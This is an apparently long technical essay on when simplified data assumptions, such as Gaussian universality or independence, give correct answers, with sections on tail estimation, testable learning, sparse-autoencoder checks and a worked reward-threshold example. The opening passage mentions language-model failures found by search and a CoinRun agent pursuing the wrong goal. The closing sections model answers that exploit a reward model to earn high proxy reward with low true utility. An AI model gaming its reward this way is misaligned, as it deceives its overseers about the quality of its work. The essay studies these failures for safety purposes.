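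Murray and colleagues designed their search to find failures, so the high failure percentages they report do not show how often failures occur in ordinary use. When the researchers reworded the prompts they had found and sampled new answers, however, most kinds of failure still recurred in tens of per cent of cases. They tested only single replies, and most of the failures look like familiar behaviour in the wrong context, not the sustained pursuit of a different goal that the CoinRun agent showed.

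## Proofs that a simplified distribution gives the right answer

Theorists have proved that some unrealistic assumptions about data still give the right answer, much as assuming equal feature frequencies gave the right scaling exponent under strong superposition. The best-developed example is Gaussian universality. For certain models with many inputs, the training and test errors depend only on the data's mean and covariance, so a theorist can replace real data with normally distributed (Gaussian) data that has the same mean and covariance and get the same errors. These proofs concern average errors, and two distributions with the same mean and covariance can still give rare events probabilities that differ by orders of magnitude. A more general defence of simple assumptions treats independence as a default estimate, to be revised when someone finds a correlation.

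### What the theorems cover

The simplest setting is a model with p weights θ that gives an input x the score θᵀx, the weighted sum of its entries. Training chooses the weights that minimise the average loss on n examples, usually plus a penalty on large weights. Universality theorems show that, as n and p grow in proportion, the training error approaches the same value as it would for Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance. Under further conditions, the same is true of the test error.

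Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues (2020), in *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*, studied inputs of the form x = σ(Ac), where c is a list of independent Gaussian numbers, A is a matrix and σ is a non-linear function. These inputs are not Gaussian, but a network with a few hidden units uses them only through a few weighted sums, and a sum of many weakly correlated terms is close to Gaussian. The paper's theorem requires σ to be smooth, the correlations to be weak enough and no single weight to dominate.

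Goldt and colleagues conjectured that the same holds for inputs from deep image generators. Their formulas matched the test error of small networks throughout training on images from generators that had learned from real photographs. But the labels came from a formula applied to c, not from people looking at the images.

In *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, Hu and Lu (2020) proved a version for two-layer networks with a random first layer that training leaves fixed. The second layer receives σ(Fᵀg), where g is the input and F holds the random weights. Both errors stay the same in the limit if one replaces these values with

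μ₀ + μ₁Fᵀg + μ₂z

where z is fresh Gaussian noise and the three constants depend only on σ. For ReLU they are about 0.40, 0.50 and 0.30. The non-linear part of the network therefore affects the errors just as random noise would.

Hu and Lu's proof requires Gaussian inputs, a smooth convex (bowl-shaped) loss, a strongly convex penalty, and labels that depend on a single direction of the input. It also requires an activation function σ that satisfies σ(−x) = −σ(x). ReLU doesn't satisfy this condition, but in simulations with 200 inputs and 600 examples, the errors with ReLU were already very close to the Gaussian ones.

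Saeed and Montanari (2022), in *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization*, removed the requirement that the loss be convex, but only for the training error. They assume the examples are i.i.d. and the scores have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, up to a constant scale. The permitted weights must also lie in a "domain of Gaussianity", a set for which the score of a new input is approximately normal. The test error needs extra conditions, and a convex loss with a strongly convex penalty is one way to meet them.

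### One swap at a time

A sum of coin flips shows why the details of a distribution can stop mattering. Let each xᵢ be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let S = (x₁ + … + xₚ)/√p. We want to know how the average of a smooth function f(S) changes when we replace the flips with normal variables gᵢ that have mean 0 and variance 1.

Swapping one coin flip for a normal variable leaves the rest of the sum, R, unchanged. If x is the flip or its replacement, expanding f(R + x/√p) gives terms in x, x², x³ and x⁴, divided by √p, p, p^(3/2) and p². The averages of x, x² and x³ are the same for both, so the first difference comes from x⁴, which averages 1 for the flip and 3 for the normal variable. One swap therefore changes the average of f by about f⁗/(12p²), where f⁗ is the fourth derivative, and all p swaps together change it by about f⁗/(12p). For f(S) = S⁴, each swap adds exactly 2/p², so swapping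 all the flips when p = 100 raises the average from 2.98 to 3.

The proof for a trained model is harder because the weights depend on the data. Hu and Lu's argument has three main steps:

1. Replace the training examples with Gaussian ones, one at a time.
2. At each swap, consider the weights that training would find without that example. They don't depend on the example, so its score under them is a sum of many small terms and is nearly normal whether the example is original or Gaussian.
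3. Show that adding the example back changes the minimum loss by an amount that depends almost entirely on this score. Each swap then has a negligible average effect, and the total error shrinks roughly as 1/√p.

With a non-convex loss, removing one example can move the best weights far away even though the minimum loss hardly changes. Saeed and Montanari therefore track a smoothed version of the minimum loss instead of the weights. They blend the two data sets as sin(t)x + cos(t)g and show that this smoothed loss barely changes as t goes from 0 to π/2.

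Another of their examples with coin flips shows that the condition on the weights is essential. The weights must form a vector of length one, and the loss is |1 − |s|| for scores s between −2 and 2, and 1 otherwise. Putting all the weight on one coin always gives a score of +1 or −1, so the training loss is zero. With Gaussian inputs, every permitted choice of weights gives a standard normal score and an expected loss of about 0.52, so the minimum training loss stays well above zero when there are many more examples than weights. Spreading the weight evenly over many coins would also give an expected loss of about 0.52, but minimizing the training loss puts all the weight on one coin, where the score is not normal.

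Very sparse inputs can cause the same problem. In another example by Saeed and Montanari, each input has exactly one non-zero entry and all the weights have the same size. The training loss is exactly 1, but with matching Gaussian inputs it is at most about 0.80.

### Where universality breaks

Real data often have non-Gaussian structure in the few directions that matter most for a task. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (Mai and Liao, 2024) considers two classes of inputs built from many independent factors, a few of which carry information about the class. It proves that Gaussian data give the right training and test errors if and only if the noise in the informative factors is Gaussian. The noise in the other factors can have nearly any symmetric distribution.

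In one of their set-ups, a single informative factor equals √2 times the label (+1 or −1), plus noise with variance 1. If the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the factor is 0.41 or 2.41 for the positive class and −0.41 or −2.41 for the negative class, so its sign always matches the label. If the noise is normal, the sign is wrong 7.9% of the time. A trained classifier also picks up noise from the other factors, so its error rates will differ from these.

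This breakdown can reverse a recommendation about which loss to use. Earlier work had proved that squared loss is best for Gaussian mixtures. But when Mai and Liao replaced the normal noise in one informative factor with coin flips, logistic loss was more accurate, even when squared loss was used with the best possible penalty. Training with squared loss uses only the means and covariances, so it can't exploit the extra structure.

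Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, found a similar dependence on the loss in regression. With squared loss, Gaussian data predicted the test error correctly even though the model's scores were not normally distributed. When they mixed some absolute error into the loss, the prediction failed. They also trained a classifier to separate handwritten 3s and 6s from 4s and 7s. Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance gave substantially different performance, while their corrected theory, which rests on a conjecture they have not proved, tracked the real performance.

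Universality can fail even when the original inputs are Gaussian. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, again studied networks with a random first layer, but let the numbers of examples and features grow as the square of the input dimension d. They compared a target that depends on one direction of the input with one that spreads over many. The Gaussian model predicts the same errors for both. Its predictions are correct for the spread-out target, but wrong for the single-direction target whenever the training loss or the test loss is not quadratic. A Gaussian model proved correct when the data grow in proportion to d can therefore give wrong predictions for larger data sets and networks.

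The correction keeps the important direction unchanged and replaces the rest with Gaussian variables. This conditional model predicts the errors correctly and is still simple enough to solve.

Heavy tails cause a different failure. Suppose one random number multiplies every entry of an input, so that some inputs are much larger than others. Adding up more entries doesn't average this number out, because they all share it. Mai and Liao review results in which the error depends on this number's distribution. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) includes data with infinite covariance, so no Gaussian distribution has the same covariance.

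The theorems also do not cover networks that learn their own features. Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*, report that the Gaussian equivalence still holds after a few small training steps on the first layer, but not after one step whose size is proportional to the number of inputs. The large step turns the weights towards the direction that determines the label. The network can then fit a curve, where before it could fit only a straight-line approximation to the target. Cui and colleagues again recover the error with a conditional Gaussian model. They use a method from physics that is not fully rigorous, but its predictions closely matched simulations.

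A Gaussian model of the data may describe early training better than late training. In *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data*, Üre, Demir and Doğan (2026) found that a two-layer network learned the mean and covariance before higher-order statistics such as skewness. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) describes similar but somewhat preliminary evidence from modified copies of an image data set. The copies all share the original's mean and covariance, and successive copies add more of its higher-order statistics.

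Ignoring these statistics can make learning look harder than it is. In the artificial task studied in *Learning from higher-order statistics, efficiently* (2023), neural networks needed far less data to learn from these statistics than models with random features did. *Sliding down the stairs* (2024) reports that networks learn faster when the hidden variables behind the data are correlated, so assuming they are independent would overstate the difficulty of learning.

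### Right on average, wrong about rare failures

Even where universality holds, it guarantees little about rare events. Saeed and Montanari define "approximately normal" by comparing averages of bounded functions that don't change abruptly. A difference that affects one input in a million hardly changes any such average, but many safety claims are about events that rare.

Suppose an input has 100 independent features, each active 10% of the time, and a system fails when at least 28 are active. On average 10 are active, with a standard deviation of 3, so the threshold is six standard deviations above the mean.

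| | Real distribution | Gaussian with the same mean and variance |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the mean | 2.37 features | 2.39 features |
| Probability of failure | 1 in 2.9 million | 1 in 1 billion |

The averages differ by less than 1%, but the real failure probability is about 350 times the Gaussian one. A system that handles a billion requests a day would fail about 350 times a day instead of once.

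Adding features reduces the ratio, to about 2.6 with 10,000 features and the threshold still six standard deviations above the mean, but the gap is larger at higher thresholds. The Gaussian estimate can also be too high. For example, the total from 100 coin flips can never be more than ten standard deviations from its mean, but the Gaussian estimate gives that outcome a positive probability.

The gap is much larger when the distribution is not close to normal. One target Wen and colleagues analyse is (G² − 1)/√2, where G is standard normal. This target has mean 0 and variance 1. When both losses are quadratic, the Gaussian model gives the right average error for it. But the target exceeds 6 about 0.2% of the time, two million times as often as a standard normal variable does.

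### Independence as a default estimate

It is hard to check probabilities this small by sampling, so people have to calculate them from what they know about a system. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask how to do this without a proof. They start from the principle that if we can estimate P(A) and P(B) but know nothing about how A and B are related, we should estimate P(A and B) as P(A) × P(B), then revise the estimate if we notice a connection.

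The main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Corrections for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on then reduce the estimate by about a third. Together, the known corrections raise the original estimate by about 30%, so assuming independence was not far off.

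The default does worse on a small logic circuit with three random input bits. The circuit outputs 1 when exactly one of two intermediate values is 1. Treating every gate's inputs as independent gives each intermediate value a 3/8 chance of being 1, so the estimated chance that the circuit outputs 1 is 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or 47%. The true chance is 25%, because the two values share an input and are highly correlated.

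Christiano and colleagues want a program, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. They give six conditions for it:

- The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- For any proof that X is at least zero, there is a corresponding argument that keeps the estimate of X at or above zero, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
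- Irrelevant arguments don't change the estimate.
- Repeating or reordering arguments doesn't change it either.
- If no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of their separate estimates.

They knew of no estimator that meets all six. Their own estimator for circuits accepts advice about which correlations to track, but it often returns probabilities below 0 or above 1.

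Such an estimator could be much faster than sampling for rare events. Distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ random trials, but for many circuits an argument about the circuit's structure can do it far faster. As evidence that the approach is widely useful, Christiano and colleagues estimate that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for over 75% of the unsolved number-theory problems listed on Wikipedia. This figure counts arguments they would find persuasive, whether or not the predictions prove correct.

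A later paper from the same research programme, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), adds the condition that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that an estimate was probably too low, it should already have raised that estimate. The paper also discusses a "no-coincidence principle", under which every mathematical expression has a heuristic argument that adequately explains it. This work makes the goal more precise, but it does not yet provide an estimator that a developer could run on an AI system.

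The main objection is that the method can assign a high probability to a false claim when a correlation goes unnoticed. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, it predicts with probability 1 that there are infinitely many pairs of numbers x and x + 1 that are both prime. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime. The calculated probability accounts for chance variation but not for the possibility of an overlooked correlation.

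New arguments don't always improve the estimate either. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, so the default estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1 and the proof has moved the estimate further from it. Christiano and colleagues expect that someone looking for misleading arguments would usually find them. For example, a developer who wanted a low failure estimate could report only the correlations that reduce it.

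The presumption doesn't justify the 0.1% estimate for the three checkers. It applies only when we know of no connection, and Knight and Leveson's programmers showed that people who work separately still find the same things difficult. Christiano and colleagues quote a more careful rule from the mathematician Terence Tao, which is to assume independence only after accounting for whatever causes the known correlation. Suppose 10% of bad outputs are hard, and each checker misses 55% of the hard ones and 5% of the rest. Each checker still misses 10% overall. If they err independently within each group, all three miss

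0.1 × 0.55³ + 0.9 × 0.05³ ≈ 1.7%

of bad outputs, about 17 times the original estimate. The conditional Gaussian models make the same kind of repair by keeping the few directions that matter and simplifying the rest.

The 1.7% figure itself rests on the default assumption that there are no other shared weaknesses within either group. Another one would raise the figure again. How far to trust the figure depends on how thoroughly people have looked for such weaknesses, which the figure doesn't show.

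## Testing an assumption on real data

No finite sample can show that data are exactly Gaussian. Showing that 100 yes-or-no features behave like independent coin flips would take on the order of 2⁵⁰ samples, about a thousand trillion. But proofs rarely use every property of the assumed distribution, so theorists have built tests for only the properties a proof uses. These tests come with guarantees that hold for any data, but so far they exist only for simple models. For language models, researchers use rougher checks, such as tail estimates, shuffled data and comparisons with untrained networks.

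### Learners that come with a test

A halfspace is a rule that divides inputs into two classes along a flat boundary. Even when some labels are wrong, fast algorithms can find a rule whose error is at most ε above that of the best halfspace, but the proofs assume Gaussian inputs. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, add a tester that examines the data first. The tester and the learner form a valid pair if they meet two conditions:

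- If the tester accepts data from some distribution with probability at least 1/4, the learner's guarantee holds for that distribution, whatever it is.
- If the inputs really do follow the assumed distribution, the tester accepts with probability at least 3/4.

The first condition requires only that the learner work on the data the tester accepts, even if those data aren't Gaussian. The second rules out a tester that rejects everything.

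Their tester for halfspaces uses moments, which are averages of products of input coordinates. For a standard Gaussian, x₁ averages 0, x₁² averages 1, x₁x₂ averages 0 and x₁⁴ averages 3. The tester estimates all the moments up to some degree and rejects if any is too far from its Gaussian value. The learner then fits a polynomial to the labels.

This works because the learner's proof uses the Gaussian assumption only to show that each halfspace has a low-degree polynomial that approximates it well on average. Such a polynomial exists if, along any direction, inputs seldom lie far from the centre and don't crowd into a narrow band. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved that any distribution with nearly Gaussian low-degree moments has both properties, so the tester only has to check those moments.

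The test is fast in theory because, for a fixed ε, its running time is polynomial in the number of dimensions. But the original version is impractical at ε = 0.1, where it compares moments up to a degree of about 281,000. Later work reduced the exponent in the running time from roughly 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε².

Measuring the learner's error on fresh labelled data can't replace the tester, because it doesn't show whether a much better halfspace exists. An error of 25% could be close to the best any halfspace can achieve, or the learner could have failed to find a nearly perfect halfspace because the inputs weren't Gaussian. A developer who only wants to know the error rate, and expects no distribution shift, can measure it without the tester.

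Some learners have no efficient tester. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved that any tester-learner pair for convex sets with Gaussian inputs needs time exponential in the number of dimensions, far more than the learner needs alone. This is true even though algorithms for learning convex sets also fit low-degree polynomials, which suggests that checking moments would work. In the proof, the inputs come from a long but finite list of Gaussian points. A tester that sees only a small part of the list can't distinguish it from a true Gaussian. But in many dimensions, a convex set can contain almost any selection of the points and exclude the others, so a learner can't use the labels of some points to predict the rest.

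Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, generalise the idea of testing only what matters. They choose a class F of yes-or-no functions and measure the largest difference that any of them can detect between two distributions P and Q:

max over f in F of | E_P[f] − E_Q[f] |

For example, a doctor might ask whether any simple decision tree picks out a group of people who are overrepresented among patients with some disease. Comparing the patients with the general population in every respect takes exponentially many samples, but the doctor only needs to compare them using the class F of simple decision trees. That takes about d/ε² samples, where d measures the complexity of F and ε is the smallest difference of interest.

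### Detecting a shift without labels

A tester-learner pair still assumes that deployment data come from the same distribution as the training data. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) drop this assumption in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*. Their learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled inputs from deployment. It either rejects or returns a classifier with a guaranteed error rate in deployment, and it must usually return one if the two sets of inputs have the same distribution.

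The older domain-adaptation bound includes a term for how differently any two models in a class can disagree in training and in deployment. Known algorithms for computing this term take exponential time even for halfspaces. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, make the problem easier by fixing the trained classifier f̂ and comparing it only with nearby classifiers f that could be the true rule:

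max over nearby f of ( P_deployment[f̂ ≠ f] − P_training[f̂ ≠ f] )

Suppose an input belongs to class 1 if it exceeds some threshold, and the training data place that threshold between 0.49 and 0.51. Any classifier with a threshold in that range can be wrong only on inputs in the range. If 1% of deployment inputs fall there, its error is at most 1%, however different the other inputs are from those in training. A test based on this idea can accept a large but harmless shift, and someone other than the developer can run it on a finished model.

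These tests need unlabelled inputs from deployment, which a developer doesn't have before release. They also can't detect a change in the correct answers, such as the one after the new tax law in the earlier example, because the inputs look the same. Klivans and colleagues therefore include in their guarantee the smallest combined error that any single model achieves in training and deployment, and they prove that no method of this kind can avoid a term of that size.

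### Testers that may abstain

Property testing means checking whether a function has some property or is far from having it, using as few evaluations as possible. For example, a safety team might want to know whether a risk score is monotone, meaning that adding a warning sign never lowers it. For n yes-or-no warning signs, known testers need roughly √n evaluations if inputs are uniformly distributed. Without that assumption, the number grows exponentially with n.

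In *Testable Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026), a tester may accept, reject or abstain. It must not abstain when the assumption about the inputs holds, and any answer it gives must be reliable under any distribution. Most of the paper's testers run the same check on real inputs and on inputs from the assumed distribution, and abstain if the results differ.

How many evaluations this extra protection requires varies greatly. A tester that assumes a distribution can check whether a function is a conjunction, such as "A and B and not C", using a number of evaluations that doesn't grow with n, while a tester with no assumption needs about n^(1/3). For monotonicity, a tester with no assumption that must choose all its evaluations in advance needs a number that grows at least exponentially in n^(1/4). Recognising that an assumption has failed can therefore take very many evaluations.

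A companion paper, *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026), shows that an assumption can be harmful even when it is almost true. With standard Gaussian inputs in n dimensions, about √n labelled samples are enough to test whether a function is a halfspace. If the variance may be slightly larger in some directions, the test needs at least about n^(2/3). For a million dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10,000 samples instead of 1,000.

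The usual tester measures the distance between the average inputs of the two classes, which halfspaces maximise. Stretching the inputs slightly in one direction increases this distance, and noisy labels near the boundary reduce it again, so a function far from any halfspace can score the same as a halfspace. Detecting the stretch would take on the order of n samples. GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers asked to improve their results, proposed that a tester that may abstain also needs on the order of n samples if it can't choose its own inputs. The researchers list this as a conjecture. If it is true, such a tester would need about as many samples as learning the halfspace takes.

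### No guarantee yet for language models

The formal results closest to modern AI systems concern small neural networks. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives the first efficient algorithms that learn certain networks and certify their error under distribution shift. For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units and suitably bounded inputs, the running time is polynomial. For deeper networks with more general units, it grows roughly as 2 to the power of k^1.5 × 2^(t−1)/ε, where k is the number of units in the first layer and t is the depth. At k = 100, t = 3 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 2^40,000.

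*Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) studies how to test whether wrong labels follow an assumed pattern, which is the nearest formal counterpart to testing an assumption about reward errors. It gives an efficient method for halfspaces with Gaussian inputs when each label is wrong with a probability that depends on the input but stays below one half. It also shows that testing a noise assumption can be far harder than learning. If every label is a coin flip, learning is trivial because no rule beats guessing, but certifying that the labels are random takes more than polynomial time. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) extends the efficient method to more general halfspaces.

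*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) gives a test of whether a language model's output distribution is close to a known reference distribution. Passing it would show that the model resembles the reference, but would not guarantee anything about how the model learned or how it would behave on other inputs.

### Estimating a tail from its largest values

The Hill estimator measures how quickly a tail shrinks, assuming it follows a power law. If P(X > x) = (u/x)^α above some threshold u, then ln(X/u) averages 1/α among the values above u. The estimator computes this average from the largest observations and inverts it to estimate α.

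Suppose the three largest values in a sample are 20, 10 and 5, and the threshold is 2.5. The values are 8, 4 and 2 times the threshold, and the natural logarithms of these ratios are 2.08, 1.39 and 0.69. Their mean is 1.39, so the estimated tail index α is 1/1.39, or 0.72. A power law with an index of 1 or less has an infinite mean, so this looks like a very heavy tail. But with only three values, even if the power law is exactly right, a 95% confidence interval for α runs from about 0.15 to 1.74, so the mean could be finite.

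The estimator also returns a number when the tail isn't a power law. For normally distributed data, it gives an index of about 6 with a threshold two standard deviations above the mean and about 11.5 with a threshold of three. Researchers should therefore try several thresholds. An index that stays level as the threshold rises supports a power law, while one that keeps climbing suggests a lighter tail.

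No choice of threshold can reveal a part of the tail that the sample doesn't reach. Researchers have measured the tails of reward models using samples of 30,000 random answers. In a sample of that size, an event with a probability of one in a million has a 97% chance of never occurring. If an event doesn't occur in the sample, we can be 95% confident only that its probability is below about one in 10,000.

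An optimiser can exploit events that a sample misses, because making very rare answers much more common may increase KL divergence only slightly. The Hill estimator can help rule out a heavy tail within the observed range, but any conclusion beyond that range assumes that the tail keeps its shape.

### Shuffled data

A surrogate is an artificial data set that keeps some properties of the real data and removes another. Shuffling a sequence, for instance, keeps the values but removes any effect of their order. A researcher computes a statistic on the real sequence and on 99 shuffled copies. If order doesn't matter, the real value has at most a 1% chance of being larger than all the others.

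How to interpret a shuffle test depends on what the shuffle removes. The earlier coin, which repeats its last result nine times in ten, has a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring tosses, and shuffling reduces this to about zero. The original sequence was stationary, so the difference is evidence of dependence, not of statistics that change over time. To test for changing statistics, a researcher could compare the same position across many sequences.

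A narrower shuffle can separate possible causes. Shuffling all the tokens in a text breaks the links both within and between sentences. Luo and colleagues instead joined sentences from different documents, which breaks only the links between sentences.

Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the statistic may not detect the relevant kind of dependence. A correlation can be zero even when one quantity determines the other, as with X and X² in the earlier example. A large enough sample can make even a tiny dependence statistically significant, so when shuffling shows that an assumption is false, someone still has to work out whether the violation is large enough to change the conclusion.

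### Data with a known answer

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues built artificial activations to test whether SAEs recover the features that generated them. The features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They set each SAE's number of latents and average number of active latents to match the true values. In one version, all features were equally rare. In the other, which is closer to real SAE data, the most common features were active about 6% of the time and the rarest about three times in a million.

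| SAE design | Features recovered, equally rare | Features recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

A researcher who tested only TopK, with equal feature frequencies, would have concluded that the method works almost perfectly. Unequal frequencies cut its recovery by more than half, and the SAEs missed mostly rare features. A dangerous concept that seldom appears in the training text would therefore be at risk of being missed.

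Reconstruction quality gave little indication that a design had failed to recover the features. In the version with unequal frequencies, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. In the other version, BatchTopK explained about 67% but matched only three of the 3,200 features well.

The artificial data here are probably easier than real data, because the features were independent and the researchers knew how many there were. If a method fails on them, that is evidence it would also fail on real data, but success is weaker evidence that it would work there, because the success may depend on the simplifications that made the true features known.

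### Comparison with a random network

On real activations, where nobody knows the true features, researchers often judge an SAE by how easily a language model can describe its latents. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether a high score shows that the SAE has found something the model learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

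- the ordinary trained model
- the model at the start of training
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token)
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding

For each SAE, another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote descriptions of 100 randomly chosen latents based on the text that activated them most. It then used each description to judge whether marked tokens in a set of passages activated the latent. The score measures how well the model separated correct from incorrect markings.

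In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models. On measures of reconstruction, these two versions were also closer to each other than to the control. Heap and colleagues found similar patterns in smaller sets of runs with ten times as much training data and with different SAE sizes and sparsity levels.

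The control helps explain the result. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a latent for that word. In the control, a word has no consistent representation, and the descriptions fail. One latent from a random network responded to the word "Christian" both in "Hans Christian Anderson" and in a sentence about Christian leaders. A latent like that is easy to describe, but it doesn't depend on the word's meaning.

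To look for a difference that the scores did not reflect, the researchers measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained model, this spread increased in later layers, and some latents responded to many tokens but still had accurate descriptions. In the random networks, latents at every depth mostly responded to one or a few tokens, and those with a wider spread tended to have worse descriptions.

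It isn't clear why random networks give such interpretable results. Text may already have a sparse structure that random weights preserve, or random layers may make their input sparser. Heap and colleagues found some support for both explanations in small models. Earlier studies found clearer gaps between trained and random networks in a one-layer language model and in models of board games. Useful concepts in a game such as chess don't have to be rare, which may explain part of the difference.

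These findings show that a high average score isn't enough evidence that SAEs on trained models have found learned features, though they don't show that the SAEs fail to find them. A score is more informative when compared with the score from a suitable random network, and a measure that distinguishes trained networks from random ones is more useful still.

Korznikov and colleagues applied the same idea to the SAE instead of the language model. They fixed parts of each SAE at random values, or let its directions move only a limited distance from random starting points, and trained the rest on activations from Gemma-2-2B. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of targeted edits, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. In the version with limited movement, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. It could still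 reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point, so this version's good scores could partly reflect real learning.

### From an assumption to a threshold

These checks are most useful when a researcher first works out what result would change the conclusion. That suggests the following procedure:

1. Name the assumption.
2. Find the step of the argument that uses it.
3. Build the mildest violation that would reverse the conclusion.
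4. Measure whether real data lie on that side.
5. Vary the size of the violation to find the threshold at which the conclusion reverses.

If reward error is independent of utility, selecting answers with a high proxy reward provably never lowers average utility below its starting level. The proof uses independence to show that a better answer is at least as likely to pass the reward threshold as a worse one. That condition can also hold when error and utility are dependent, for example if the reward model is more generous to better answers. A developer therefore needs to check how the chance of passing changes with answer quality, and does not need to establish full independence.

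For the violation, suppose utility and error are independent for nearly all answers, and both are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. A small share of answers exploit the reward model, each with a utility of −2 and a proxy reward of 5. At a threshold of 4, a fraction s = 0.23% of ordinary answers pass, and their average utility is m = 2.21. Average utility among all passing answers drops below the overall average once the share of exploits exceeds

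sm / (2(1 − s)) ≈ 0.26%

At that share, the proxy and true utility still have a correlation of 0.67 across all answers, compared with 0.71 without exploits.

The fourth step requires labels, and labelling answers that pass the threshold reveals more exploits than labelling a random sample. A random sample of 100 answers has a 77% chance of containing no exploits. Exploits make up about 53% of the answers that pass the threshold, so labelling 100 of those would reveal dozens. Finding 100 passing answers requires generating and scoring about 20,000, but people need to label only the 100 that pass.

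The labels must also come from a source that doesn't share the reward model's mistakes. If the same confident but wrong answers fool the raters, they will rate them highly and the check will miss the exploits. Math problems with known solutions avoid this difficulty, though a reward model may make different errors on them than on open-ended questions.

The last step varies the share of exploits while keeping the threshold at 4. The table's final column shows the results after shuffling the errors among the answers, which preserves the distributions of utility and error but removes the dependence between them.

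| Share of exploits | Average utility of passing answers | After shuffling the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| 0.01% | 2.04 | 2.12 |
| 0.1% | 0.95 | 1.55 |
| 0.26% | −0.01 | 1.04 |
| 1% | −1.21 | 0.40 |

Large errors lower average utility even after shuffling, but never below the overall average, as the theorem requires. The rest of the decline comes from the dependence between error and utility. The maze experiments on goal misgeneralisation similarly varied the share of levels that distinguished the two goals.

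The critical share also falls as the developer optimises more strongly, from 5.6% at a threshold of 2 to 0.26% at 4 and 0.03% at 5. If exploits make up a constant 0.1% of answers, average utility rises from 1.28 at a threshold of 2 to 1.54 at 3, then falls to 0.95 at 4 and −1.21 at 5. Gao and colleagues measured a similar rise and fall, but here it happens even though every ordinary answer has light-tailed, independent errors. A developer who checked the answers only at thresholds of 2 and 3 would see utility improve and miss the later fall, so the top-scoring answers need fresh labels each time the optimisation gets stronger.
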